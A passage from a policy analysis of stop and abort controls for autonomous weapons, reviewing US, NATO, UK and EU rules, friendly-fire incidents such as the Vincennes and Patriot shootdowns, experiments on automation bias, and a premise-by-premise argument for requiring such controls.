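- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases with personnel, or crewed ships and vehicles, against sudden or massed attacks;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels on operations;
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, such as electronic jamming.

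The two exemptions for supervised weapons cover only those that select "materiel" targets, meaning equipment. The power to stop a weapon makes the most practical difference under the directive in these exemptions. A ship's gun that shoots down missiles under supervision can skip the senior review. If its operators had no way to end an engagement, the gun would not count as operator-supervised and would need both approvals. The directive gives designers a reason to include a stop in some defensive weapons but does not require one.

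The road robot would probably not qualify, even with a supervisor and a stop button, because its task of closing a road to enemy vehicles is broader than intercepting an attack on a base or a crew.

Some weapons fall outside the directive, including mines, unguided munitions and munitions that an operator steers by hand. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior review in an urgent military need. The waiver clause covers the approvals and their associated checks. It does not mention the underlying rules on interfaces and on terminating engagements, so those should still apply, but three senior officials would no longer verify compliance. The legal review should also still be required. The 2012 version expressly said that it could not be waived. The 2023 version dropped that sentence but also requires legal reviews in a part that the waiver clause does not cover.

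Breaking Defense, a news site, reported that the 2023 rewrite expanded the directive from 15 pages to 24 and added a flowchart and a working group to help programmes through the review. It said the rewrite imposed no major new limits. Congress has since added reporting duties. According to the Congressional Research Service, the department must notify the defence committees within 30 days of any change to the directive. It must also notify Congress of any waiver and, until the end of 2029, report each year on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. These statutory duties do not stop the department from changing the directive.

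### The update ordered in 2026

The White House memorandum's 90-day deadline for updating the directive was 3 September. On 24 July, Just Security described the update as still pending. No new version seems to have been published since, so the 2023 text is the latest public version.

The memorandum gives some indication of what the next version may contain. It calls for all AI that US national security agencies adopt to be "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". Stopping a weapon is one kind of corrective action, but so is retraining its software after a bad strike. A weapon could therefore meet this definition without any means of breaking off an attack.

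The memorandum is much stricter about preventing outsiders from stopping a system. Agencies must ensure, by contract or other means, that no company or adversary can disable or degrade an AI system that US forces depend on. Companies also may not materially modify such a system without the government's knowledge and approval. A supplier therefore could not keep a remote switch for turning off software that it thinks the military is misusing. The military can still have its own stop controls, but engineers have another reason to protect the command path, since a stop that an outsider could trigger would violate the policy.

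In his letter, Gallego asks how a fast revision would keep the existing safeguards. He worries about friendly fire, civilian deaths and sabotage. An adversary might manipulate a hastily fielded weapon into causing an incident on an ally's territory, so that the ally restricts US bases or overflights. A stop control would help against this only if the adversary could not block it.

### Governability outside the United States

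NATO adopted a similar principle, also called "governability", in its AI strategy of October 2021. Members' AI applications are to allow appropriate interaction between people and machines, the detection and avoidance of unintended consequences, and steps "such as disengagement or deactivation" when a system behaves in unintended ways. The US principle requires the ability to disengage or deactivate a system, but NATO's lists these steps only as examples, so a member could choose another response. The strategy is a political commitment without the force of a treaty.

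The *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, which the US State Department issued in November 2023, is weaker still. It is not legally binding, and it says that states "should" put appropriate safeguards in place, such as an ability to respond to unintended behaviour, "for example by disengaging or deactivating deployed systems". The Congressional Research Service counted 58 endorsing states as of 27 November 2024, not including Russia or China.

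The United Kingdom's Ministry of Defence published JSP 936, a directive on dependable AI, in November 2024. The directive is mandatory within the ministry and puts into practice the AI principles the ministry adopted in 2022. The principle on responsibility requires "clearly defined means by which human control is exercised" throughout a system's life, so a project team has to explain how people control the system from development to retirement. But the principle does not name a stop among those means, and a team could rely on limits set before launch.

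The American, NATO and multinational texts are also limited in that they call for disengagement only when the system behaves in unintended ways. Suppose the road robot correctly identifies an enemy truck and aims at it, and a school bus then stops alongside. The robot is still doing what its designers intended, but the situation has changed. Humanitarian law may then require the crew to suspend the attack, but a governability principle, read literally, does not require the robot to have a control for doing so. In practice, a control for malfunctions would often work in both cases. But an engineer who designs only for malfunctions might build a shutdown that takes a minute, which is too slow to protect the bus.

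### The EU's stop button and its military exclusion

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, includes a stop requirement for some civilian AI. Article 14 covers human oversight of "high-risk" systems, such as software that employers use to rank job applicants. Once the high-risk rules apply, providers will have to design each system so that overseers can intervene or interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt in a safe state. Providers will also have to help overseers understand a system's limits and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. These requirements apply "as appropriate and proportionate", so the details can vary with the risk.

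Article 2 of the EU AI Act excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever develops or uses them. EU law will therefore require a way to interrupt the recruitment software but not the armed robot. The act can still apply if a police force uses the robot's camera software for civilian work.

The exclusion exists because national security remains the responsibility of the member states, and the act's preamble describes international law as the more appropriate framework for AI in the context of lethal force. But international law has no equivalent of Article 14 that generally requires weapons to have a stop function. Article 14 would also be hard to apply to weapons unchanged, because it assumes that a safe state exists, and a munition in flight or a gun defending a ship may not have one.

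### Bills before the US Congress

The US Congress could turn parts of this policy into law. The Senate Armed Services Committee included rules on autonomous weapons in its draft of the annual defence act for fiscal year 2027. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Senate Panel Would Authorize New Four-Star Command for Autonomous Systems* reports that the committee approved the bill by 18 votes to 9 in June 2026. The draft would write the directive's review process into law and create a repository for failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Besides the methods for intervention or termination mentioned earlier, Liang lists fail-safe mechanisms that enable manual control, adequate monitoring data for controllers, and records of the data and logic behind each choice of target.

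The repository may be as useful as the stop rule, since it would produce evidence on how often operators need to intervene. Enforcement looks less certain. The draft makes the Pentagon's independent office for operational testing responsible for confirming that these weapons work in realistic conditions, but Liang notes that the department's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

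The draft also forbids lethal force "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment", as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026). If enacted, it would write the directive's flexible phrase into law, along with the list that explains it.

The committee took substantial parts of its text from the U.S. Senate's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act* (2026), a bill by Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam. The bill would require mechanisms that let commanders or operators "intervene in or terminate the use of force" during a mission. Its qualifiers could greatly weaken this requirement, which applies only "to the maximum extent practicable" and "when appropriate given system design".

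The condition about system design is partly circular. If engineers build a missile without a data link, an abort command is arguably not appropriate given its design, so the duty no longer applies, even though it should have governed the decision to omit the link. Practicability is a reasonable limit, since some weapons have no room or power for a link. A stricter bill could keep that limit but require the Pentagon to record why a stop was impracticable and who accepted the risk. Liang's summary of the committee draft does not mention either qualifier. If the final act retains them, the duty's effect will depend largely on how the Pentagon applies them.

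The Kelly bill also calls for fail-safe mechanisms that enable manual control when an enemy has jammed or spoofed the weapon. This is difficult for a distant weapon because jamming may cut the link that manual control needs. Designers would have to provide a second link or a safe behaviour that the weapon adopts when it has no link.

U.S. Senator Adam Schiff introduced a separate bill, the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (2026), on 8 June. Its stated purpose is to set design and safety requirements for autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. The Senate referred it to the Armed Services Committee.

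Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that favours stricter rules, complained in *Senate NDAA Draft Strengthens Human Oversight of Autonomous Weapons* that the House of Representatives' draft of the defence act calls for updated policies on autonomous weapons but does not strengthen requirements for human oversight and control. The two chambers have to agree on one text, so they could still drop the Senate's stop rule. The act was not final when National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* discussed the bill in October 2026. By then the Army had ordered faster fielding of autonomous combat vehicles and artillery by fiscal year 2028, so some of these weapons may be well into development before any statute applies to them.

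| Instrument | What it requires | Scope | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hague Convention VIII (1907) | Mines and torpedoes become harmless after a set time or event | Contact mines and torpedoes at sea | Binding on parties, if all belligerents are parties |
| CCW Amended Protocol II (1996) | At most 10% fail to self-destruct in 30 days; at most 1 in 1,000 works after 120 days | Scattered anti-personnel mines, and hand-laid ones outside guarded areas | Binding on parties |
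| First Additional Protocol, Article 57 (1977) | People cancel or suspend an attack that proves unlawful | All attacks; no specific equipment | Binding on parties; similar customary rule |
| Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Procedures to deactivate functions; weapon terminates or asks if it cannot keep its limits | US autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, with exclusions | Binding within the department, which can revise it |
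| US "governable" principle (2020) | Ability to disengage or deactivate systems that misbehave | US military AI | Department policy |
| NATO governability principle (2021) | Ability to take steps such as deactivation | Members' military AI | Political commitment |
| Political Declaration (2023) | Safeguards, with deactivation as an example | Military AI of endorsing states | Not binding |
| JSP 936 (2024) | Defined means of human control | UK military AI | Mandatory within the ministry |
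| EU AI Act, Article 14 (2024) | Stop button or similar procedure | High-risk civilian AI; excludes purely military systems | Binding EU law, once the high-risk rules apply |
| Senate defence bill for 2027 | Methods for intervention or termination; fail-safe manual control | US autonomous weapons and military AI | Committee draft, not law as of October 2026 |

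## Whether people can intervene in time

Accident inquiries and experiments offer evidence on how often people notice a wrongful attack and stop it in time. There are few inquiries, but they describe real crews under pressure. Most concern air and missile defence, where armies and navies have used automated weapons for decades.

| Incident | Weapon | People killed | Time available |
|---|---|---|---|
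| Iran Air Flight 655, 3 July 1988 | Missiles from the cruiser USS Vincennes | 290 | Seven minutes from detection; under one minute for the captain's final decision |
| British Tornado, 22 March 2003 | Patriot battery | 2 | About one minute |
| US Navy F/A-18, 2 April 2003 | Patriot battery | 1 | No public figure |
| Lohatlha, South Africa, 12 October 2007 | 35 mm anti-aircraft gun | 9 | Seconds |
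| Two US Navy F/A-18s, 21 December 2024 | Missiles from the cruiser USS Gettysburg | 0 | Both launches within about two minutes |

### The Patriot shootdowns

The Patriot is an American ground-based system that fires interceptor missiles at aircraft and ballistic missiles. Hawley (2017) describes its two modes in *Patriot Wars*. In semi-automatic mode it fires only after an operator authorises the engagement, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator halts it. Operators can also abort an interceptor in flight, so in principle the crew has two opportunities to stop a mistaken attack. Hawley, a US Army psychologist with more than 35 years' experience of the system, criticises how the army used it.

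During the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado that was returning to base. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the Royal Air Force's inquiry. The Patriot's computer had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The computer's criteria for these missiles covered the many types available worldwide and were so broad that the Tornado's descent met them.

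The crew checked for a reply from the jet's identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment, which answers a coded radio query automatically. None came, most likely because the equipment had lost power. The battery also lacked the codes for a simpler IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used. Some of the battery's communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the crew saw little of the wider air picture.

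The crew had about one minute to decide, which was long enough to hold fire. The inquiry found that if they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. But the army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and their screen showed the aircraft as a missile coming straight at them. They did not notice the error, so a faster stop control would not have helped.

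US and British investigators emphasised different causes. According to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), a US military news story, Central Command attributed the misidentification to the failed IFF equipment and found that the crew had followed procedures and rules of engagement. The British board named eight contributory factors, including those rules and the crew's training. It is also unclear how automatic the launch was. The Ministry of Defence states that the crew launched the missile, while Hawley traces both shootdowns to the army's reliance on automatic mode.

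After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted a second look before any launch. They had batteries put their launchers on standby while the system stayed in automatic mode, which amounted to a hold-fire control. Then radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, though by Hawley's account he meant only to prepare for a launch. The system was still in automatic mode, and the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's seeker searched for a ballistic missile, found none and locked on to a Navy F/A-18.

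The hold would not have met ISO 13850's requirements for an emergency stop, because lifting it was enough to restart the attack. The tactical director either didn't know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot under pressure.

An army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because it thought he had enough evidence to terminate the engagement after launch and had not done so. Hawley calls this hindsight bias and doubts that the launch crew ever knew they had engaged an F/A-18. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reports that the military, in its published summary, said soldiers had violated standard launch procedures but gave no details. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how this fits with Hawley's view that the crews did what the army had trained them to do.

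The ratio of real to false alarms helps to explain why crews trusted the system. The Defense Science Board (2005), an advisory committee to the US defence secretary, counted nine engagements of enemy ballistic missiles amid some 41,000 coalition sorties, and judged eight successful and the ninth probably so. Suppose a system wrongly reports one sortie in 20,000 as a missile. Over 41,000 sorties, it would produce about two false alarms alongside the nine real ones. A crew that believed every alarm would be right nine times out of eleven and would shoot down two friendly aircraft. The error rate is invented, and the F/A-18 case began with a false track rather than a misread aircraft, but these totals match the campaign's. When alarms are usually right, operators get little practice in doubting them.

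### Two cruisers and a gun

The Aegis combat system on USS Vincennes tracked and displayed aircraft but could not identify their type. The crew decided that Iran Air Flight 655 was a fighter and fired at it. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) found that the system had recorded accurate data throughout.

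The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from an airfield that also served the military. A crew member picked up an IFF signal that the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters and labelled the airliner an F-14. The signal appeared only once and may have come from a military aircraft on the ground. Later, a petty officer repeatedly reported that the aircraft was descending towards the ship, although his own display would have shown it climbing. The officer advising the captain passed this report on without checking the display in front of him.

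Seven minutes and five seconds passed between detection and the decision to fire. The captain, William Rogers, learned of a possible threat about four minutes before the decision. He asked for permission to engage at 20 miles, but held off because the ship had detected no radar emissions from the aircraft that would confirm the threat. His own display stayed on the gunboats. By the time the aircraft was nine miles away, he believed he could wait no longer, and his final decision took less than a minute.

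Medical experts whom the investigators consulted suggested that the petty officer's error was a case of "scenario fulfilment", in which people who are sure of what is happening reject or misread information that doesn't fit. A stop button would have been little use on the Vincennes, because the people who could have pressed it shared the same mistaken belief. Requiring human approval was no better protection, since a human approved the attack.

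Two senior officers who reviewed the investigation disagreed about how much the altitude error mattered. General George Crist, the head of Central Command, thought the last report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought this one report was unlikely to have been decisive. He placed the principal responsibility on Iran, for letting an airliner fly into a gunfight. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* shows that Crowe's first public account had described the plane as diving and outside its usual air corridor, whereas investigators found it climbing and inside the corridor.

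According to the Iran Chamber Society's *Shooting Down Iran Air Flight 655*, the crew of another American warship, USS Sides, judged the aircraft non-hostile seconds before Vincennes fired. If so, the available information was enough for a correct judgment, at least on a ship that wasn't in the gun battle.

A similar failure occurred in the Red Sea in December 2024, after an attack by Houthi forces from Yemen. USS Gettysburg, another Aegis cruiser, fired at two F/A-18s returning to an American aircraft carrier. The first crew ejected before the missile struck, and the second missile passed one or two plane lengths behind its target. *Five minutes of chaos* (Air Force Times, 2025) reports the Navy's findings. At 11:25 p.m. the strike group's legal officer noticed signs that a supposed enemy missile was a friendly aircraft, and someone said over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." The battle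 watch captain gave no order to hold fire, cease fire or break off the engagement for almost five minutes. The cruiser launched both missiles between 11:25 and 11:26, so an immediate order might have prevented the second launch, but five minutes later it was too late to prevent either.

The crew had a command for stopping and the authority to use it, but the information did not reach the right people. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describes calls to cease fire that people on board ignored or didn't hear. The sailors on watch also didn't know that the IFF system, which should have identified the jets, wasn't working. In 1988, Crowe had found that the captain of Vincennes had no other prudent course. The Gettysburg investigators concluded that their captain's decision was "neither responsible nor prudent", but also that people at several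 levels could have prevented it. The ship also targeted a third F/A-18 but did not fire, for reasons the news accounts don't give.

During a live-fire exercise at Lohatlha, a computerised twin-barrelled gun jammed and then fired out of control, killing nine South African soldiers and wounding more than a dozen. The cause was a mechanical or electronic malfunction, not a mistaken identification. Early press reports speculated about a software fault, but the defence ministry later attributed the accident to a mechanical failure. The two barrels of such a gun together fire about 18 rounds a second, too fast for a stop button to prevent all harm. A physical limit that kept the barrels from pointing at people would not depend on anyone reacting in time.

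These cases cannot show how often people fail to intervene, because inquiries follow disasters and published reports rarely describe an operator who recognised a false track and held fire. Patriot crews may have dismissed other false alarms in the same weeks, so two wrong engagements out of eleven is not their failure rate.

### What experiments have measured

Experiments can count successful interventions as well as failed ones. *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of 62 US cadets who spent three months in command-and-control exercises with an adviser. The adviser was a humanoid robot for 41 cadets and a human for the other 21. The cadets then faced an imaginary war in which they chose among five options, ranging from sacrificing all the soldiers to sacrificing all the civilians.

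After making a first choice, each cadet received advice to minimise total deaths, which favoured sacrificing the civilians. Thirty of the 62 changed their answers, 49% of those advised by the robot and 48% of those advised by the human. The adviser then recommended the opposite, and 28 of the 30 changed again. About half of the 30 returned to their original choice.

The cadets seem to have deferred no more to a machine than to a person, but the groups were so small that the study could easily have missed a true difference of 20 percentage points. No group answered twice without advice, so some cadets may have changed their answers only because the experimenters asked again. The study also used a moral trade-off with no correct answer, so it cannot show whether the cadets would have caught a machine's mistake.

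Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, used a task with correct answers. In their first experiment, 135 people played drone operators. In each of 12 rounds, they saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, four marked as enemies and four as civilian allies. One image then reappeared without its mark, and they had to remember whether it had been marked as an enemy or an ally. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer at random. The participants then answered again and decided whether to fire a missile.

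The robot told participants that it could be wrong and that the decision was theirs. When it disagreed with them, they still reversed their identifications in 58.3% of cases and their decisions about killing in 61.9%. When it agreed, they almost never changed their minds. Their first answers were right 72.1% of the time, but after a disagreement accuracy fell to 53.8%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

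The figures also show that participants didn't follow the robot blindly. If they had been equally likely to abandon right and wrong answers, their accuracy after a disagreement would have been about 46% (0.721 × 0.417 + 0.279 × 0.583). It was actually 53.8%, which implies that they gave up about 53% of their correct answers and 72% of their wrong ones, assuming that their first answers were equally accurate whether or not the robot went on to disagree. They had some ability to tell when they were right, but not enough to be a dependable check on the robot.

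Holbrook and colleagues did not compare the robot with a human adviser, so their result may reflect how people take advice when unsure, not a special trust in machines. The distinction matters little for a weapon's operator, because the operator fails to correct the machine's error in either case. A more serious limitation is that the task tested memory for briefly shown images, and the researchers did not intend it to copy real military procedure. An operator with a clear, steady picture of an ambulance would presumably be harder to persuade that she had seen something else. The confidence ratings support this, since participants who kept their answers had initially been more confident (66 on a scale of 100) than those who reversed them (49).

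In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Horowitz and Lauren Kahn gave an identification task to 9,000 adults in nine countries. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Automation bias appeared among those who knew a little about AI and levelled off among those who knew the most. A short introductory course could therefore make operators trust a system more than it deserves, although the evidence is only suggestive for soldiers because the participants were drawn from the general public.

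An older experiment comes closer to aborting an attack. In a 2007 study of operator capacity, Mary Cummings and Stephanie Guerlain had 42 US Navy personnel redirect simulated missiles in flight towards urgent new targets. Each person supervised 8, 12 or 16 missiles at once. With 16, their performance and awareness of the situation were significantly worse. Performance tended to break down when people were busy more than about 70% of the time. The threshold of 16 is specific to that interface and those tasks, and the missiles did not misidentify targets. An operator who also had to look for errors would probably reach the limit with fewer missiles.

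### Why people miss the moment

Long periods without incident make people worse at watching. In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the US Army's air defence centre, asked how crews could be vigilant at the right time, given "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley answers that it is unrealistic to expect people who monitor automation to stay vigilant for long periods. Operators also lose track of the situation while the machine does the work, so when something goes wrong, they first have to use part of the time left for stopping the weapon to work out what is happening.

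An operator has even less time to intervene when she supervises more weapons. Suppose she checks 16 loitering munitions in turn for 5 seconds each, so that a full round takes 80 seconds. In the earlier example, the munition diving towards an ambulance left her 12 seconds, and she needed 11 of them once she was looking at the right picture. With 16 munitions, she would have to turn to that picture within one second of the error becoming visible, and the chance of this is about 1 in 80. An alarm could direct her attention, but the software can raise one only if it detects some sign of its own mistake, such as low confidence in the identification. The case of the Patriot and the Tornado shows that a system can be wrong without any such sign.

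Repeatedly using a faulty system can also bias an operator's own judgment. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* describes three experiments in which people who had worked with a biased AI kept making the same errors when they later worked without it. The experiments were not military, but if crews behave the same way, an operator who has trained for months with a flawed classifier may no longer provide an independent check on it.

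Displays can hide information that the system has. On the Vincennes, altitude was shown on individual consoles, so the captain had to rely on what his staff told him. Crowe visited a mock-up of the system and thought the captain needed a way to separate crucial information from the rest. He suggested showing on the large shared screen whether a contact was ascending or descending.

Even a crew with good displays and full attention may have strong reasons not to stop. Let *p* be the probability that a contact is a real attacker, *A* the harm if a real attack gets through and *B* the harm of shooting down the wrong aircraft. Firing leads to less expected harm than holding fire when

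*p* × *A* > (1 − *p*) × *B*, or *p* > *B* ÷ (*A* + *B*).

If a ship's commander considers losing the ship ten times as bad as shooting down the wrong aircraft, he should fire whenever the probability of a real attack is above 1 in 11. By that standard, he will knowingly accept many mistaken attacks. A year before the Vincennes incident, Iraqi missiles had hit the frigate USS Stark in the same waters and killed 37 sailors. The Navy then revised its rules of engagement to stress that captains did not have to wait for an attacker to shoot first. The rule is defensible for a ship under threat, but it weakens any safeguard that depends on the captain's willingness to hold fire.

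The calculation leaves out the option of waiting. If a few more seconds would reveal what the contact is and still leave time to fire, waiting can be better than deciding immediately whether to fire. The crew that fired on the Tornado probably had that option, since the aircraft was about to change its flight path. The captain of the Vincennes had already waited once, when the contact was 20 miles away.

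### What might help

Researchers have measured the effects of few remedies for over-reliance on AI, and the best figures come from civilian tasks. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested ways to make people think before accepting an AI's suggestion. Their 199 participants answered questions about nutrition. Some had to answer first, some had to wait for the suggestion, and others saw it only if they asked. These designs reduced over-reliance compared with immediately showing the suggestion and an explanation, but people tended to dislike the most effective ones.

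A forced delay of this kind might have saved the Tornado, but a ballistic missile can arrive too quickly to allow one. Asking operators to commit to an answer before they see the machine's may also help less when the stakes feel higher. Holbrook's participants had all given an answer before the robot gave its view, and most still changed their answers when it disagreed.

Training is the most common response to an accident. After 2003, the US Army added exercises based on the shootdowns and taught Patriot crews to question the system's classifications. Hawley reports no measured effect and writes that similar incidents still happened in operational tests of software upgrades, especially when events departed from the script. The Army had not made the courses substantially longer, and it still moved operators to other jobs before they became expert. Hawley recommends practice on difficult cases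 where the system may be wrong, instead of drills that reward pressing the right buttons quickly.

Fixing the information crews receive may do more than asking them to be alert. In the Gettysburg shootdown, a working IFF display would have given the crew a reason to doubt the target before launch. The Navy later found that the IFF fault affected other ships. The War Zone reports that the Navy has spent more than $55 million correcting problems in Aegis and has begun 15 training initiatives. The Navy has published no figures on whether misidentifications have fallen.

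The remaining option is to take the decision away from the crew under threat. The Defense Science Board recommended more operator control over the Patriot. After the F/A-18 shootdown, the Air Force went further and forbade batteries to fire without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley thinks this in effect took the Patriot out of the fight, because a ballistic missile often arrives before anyone can obtain permission. He accepts a high degree of automation against a large missile attack, which could overwhelm operators who had to approve each shot. Patriot batteries fired no more missiles in that campaign, but Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles at them either, so the rule's effect on interceptions was not tested.

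## The case for mandatory stop controls, premise by premise

Crews often notice a mistaken attack too late, as the accidents and experiments show. But a crew that notices in time still needs a control to act with, and no treaty in force requires most weapons to have one. The argument for a new rule has five premises:

1. Attackers must cancel or suspend an attack when it becomes apparent that it would be unlawful.
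2. Weapons that act after activation will sometimes meet situations that their users did not foresee.
3. A stop control lets users act on what they learn.
4. Stop controls prevent more harm than they cause.
5. Armies will not adopt them widely enough of their own accord.

Therefore, the law should require stop controls.

A stop control here means any control a person can use during an attack to hold fire, abort, recall the weapon or shut it down. Premise 1 describes existing law. The other premises are claims about how weapons, crews and armies behave, and they are truer of some weapons than others.

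### Premise 1: the duty to call off an attack

Article 57(2)(b) of the First Additional Protocol requires that an attack "be cancelled or suspended if it becomes apparent" that it would violate distinction or proportionality, or that the target has special protection, as a hospital does. The clause does not mention surrendering soldiers, but another article prohibits attacking them, and the ICRC's *Precautions in attack* summarises the duty as covering any attack that turns out to be prohibited.

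The protocol's rules on verifying targets and choosing weapons address "those who plan or decide upon an attack", but the clause on cancelling an attack doesn't specify who must act. Quéguiner (2006), in *Precautions under the law governing the conduct of hostilities*, reads it as binding everyone involved, down to the crew. In his example, a tank driver ordered to destroy a bridge sees that fleeing civilians are sheltering under it. The driver must at least suspend the attack until they leave or his superiors confirm the order in light of the new facts.

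Nobody can recall a rifle bullet or an artillery shell, but humanitarian law does not forbid either for that reason. When the United Kingdom ratified the protocol, it declared that the duty to cancel an attack applies only to people who have the authority and the practical possibility to do so. On that reading, Article 57(2)(b) obliges soldiers to use the controls they have but leaves armies free to buy weapons without any. Quéguiner, who was a legal adviser at the ICRC, similarly finds that states have no legal duty to acquire the most precise weapons on the market, even if they can afford them.

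A bullet arrives almost at once, however, so little can become apparent after the shot, while a munition that circles for an hour gives its users that long to learn something new. Quéguiner also argues that once a state owns precise weapons, it must use them where practicable. By the same reasoning, an army that has a loitering munition in versions with and without an abort function should use the one with it near civilians if it can. This creates an awkward incentive to buy only the cheaper version, which lacks the function, because the army then never faces the choice.

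Existing law therefore does not require armies to buy weapons they can recall, so stop controls are not already compulsory. The argument that they should be still stands, because it relies only on the premises that the duty to cancel exists and that some weapons make it impossible to perform.

Another objection is that software could do the cancelling. Jensen (2020), in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict*, argues that Article 57 prescribes an analysis but does not require a human to carry it out, and that machines may one day do it as well or better. He quotes the ICRC's view that the people who plan, decide on and carry out attacks must make these judgments, and that AI systems must be designed to enable them to. Even if Jensen is right about the law, his prediction is about future weapons. If a munition mistakes an ambulance for an army truck, its software has already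 got the analysis wrong, and a person with a stop control is the obvious backup.

The word "apparent" also leaves a gap, because the duty to cancel begins only when somebody knows of the problem, and the users of a weapon that sends nothing back may never learn of one. The separate duty to verify targets closes part of this gap. Quéguiner notes that attackers must update their information if time passes between the decision and the attack. This is hard to do with a weapon that flies for hours without reporting.

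### Premise 2: situations nobody foresaw

The philosopher Robert Sparrow (2015), in *Twenty Seconds to Comply*, distinguishes autonomous weapons on a "tight leash" from those on a "long leash". On a tight leash, the weapon chooses among a few targets that its user was watching at launch and strikes soon afterwards. On a long leash, it may travel or loiter for a long time and attack targets that nobody had singled out. The Harpy NG, a newer version of Israel's radar-hunting Harpy drone, can stay in the air for up to nine hours. In that time, a radar crew may surrender, an ambulance may park beside the radar, or the two sides may agree to a ceasefire.

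Surprises also occur when people choose every target. On 14 April 1999, during the Kosovo war, NATO aircraft repeatedly attacked vehicles that planners took for a military convoy. The planners then began to doubt this, because Yugoslav forces did not usually travel in such large convoys. According to Quéguiner, NATO suspended the operation for more than 20 minutes and sent a slower aircraft to check. After reports that the convoy included civilian vehicles, NATO cancelled all further attacks. He adds that the planners should have had these doubts before the first attack. Their doubts came from knowing how the enemy normally moved, which software that only recognises trucks would not take into account.

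*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025), an article that defends the legality of autonomous weapons, argues that reliable weapons for attacking equipment make fairly predictable mistakes. For example, an anti-tank weapon may attack heavy construction vehicles. A commander can consider that risk before using the weapon, and the attack may still be lawful if the military aim is important enough and no more discriminate weapon is available. On this view, commanders should deal with surprises by choosing carefully when and where to use the weapon.

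Care before launch reduces surprises but does not eliminate them. A commander may know that a weapon confuses excavators with tanks without knowing that a road crew will arrive at three o'clock. Premise 2 requires only occasional surprises, so the objection does not refute it. How often surprises occur still matters for the rest of the argument, because they should be much rarer for a gun that shoots at incoming missiles over open sea than for a munition that searches the edge of a town.

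### Premise 3: acting on new information

A stop control can work even after a weapon is launched. At a press briefing on 18 April 1999, during the Kosovo war, NATO described an attack on an enemy radar in which the pilot noticed, with his weapon already on its way, that the site was near a church. He steered the weapon off the target, which would have been impossible with an unguided bomb, and it exploded harmlessly in the woods.

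He had a working link and enough time, but many operators will have neither. A missile approaching a ship may leave its crew only seconds. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) lists limited bandwidth, delay and unstable signals among the problems that robots face when they move from civilian to military settings. Sparrow raises both problems, poor communications and lack of time, against a rule requiring human permission for each attack. A weapon under that rule could not attack where communications were down or events moved too fast for people to decide well, the conditions in which armies most want autonomy.

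His objection is weaker against a stop than against a permission rule, because a weapon with a stop can keep operating when the link fails, although civilians lose the stop's protection until contact returns. In the earlier illustrative calculation, a stop that depended on the link and on the operator's attention and speed prevented about half of the wrongful attacks. That is still a substantial benefit, so premise 3 holds if it claims only that a stop lets users act when the link works and there is enough time.

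Hepworth and colleagues object more generally to "meaningful human control", a phrase that campaigners and diplomats have used for years. They think it assumes machines with little autonomy and people who manage them in detail. They would instead have people command machines much as officers in many Western armies command subordinates, by giving them an aim and limits and leaving the execution to them. But an officer who delegates a task can still call it off. One account of this style of command that they cite lists monitoring the situation among its functions, and monitoring would have little point if the commander could not intervene. Their proposal is a good reason not to require approval of every movement, but it is compatible with a stop control.

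### Premise 4: more harm prevented than caused

Stop controls can do harm. An operator may press the stop by mistake, or an enemy may find a way to trigger it. A stop may leave people undefended, and having one may make commanders overconfident. These military drawbacks have to count in deciding whether to require stop controls. Schmitt and Thurnher (2013), in *Out of the Loop*, describe the law of armed conflict as a balance between a state's interest in fighting effectively and its interest in minimising harm to those involved.

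A calculation with invented figures shows how much depends on the weapon. Suppose that 20 of every 1,000 attacks are wrongful and that the stop prevents half of them, which makes 10. Let *H* be the harm that each prevented attack would have done, *m* the number of lawful attacks that somebody stops by mistake, and *L* the harm that follows from each of those mistakes. The stop does more good than harm if

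10 × *H* > *m* × *L*.

If a munition is hunting supply trucks, a mistaken stop lets one truck through. If that is a tenth as bad as a wrongful attack, the stop control is worth having as long as it causes fewer than 100 mistaken stops. On a ship under missile attack, a mistaken stop may kill the crew. If that is ten times as bad as a wrongful attack, a single mistaken stop cancels out the benefit. Armies do not seem to have published counts of mistaken stops, so outsiders cannot put real numbers into the formula.

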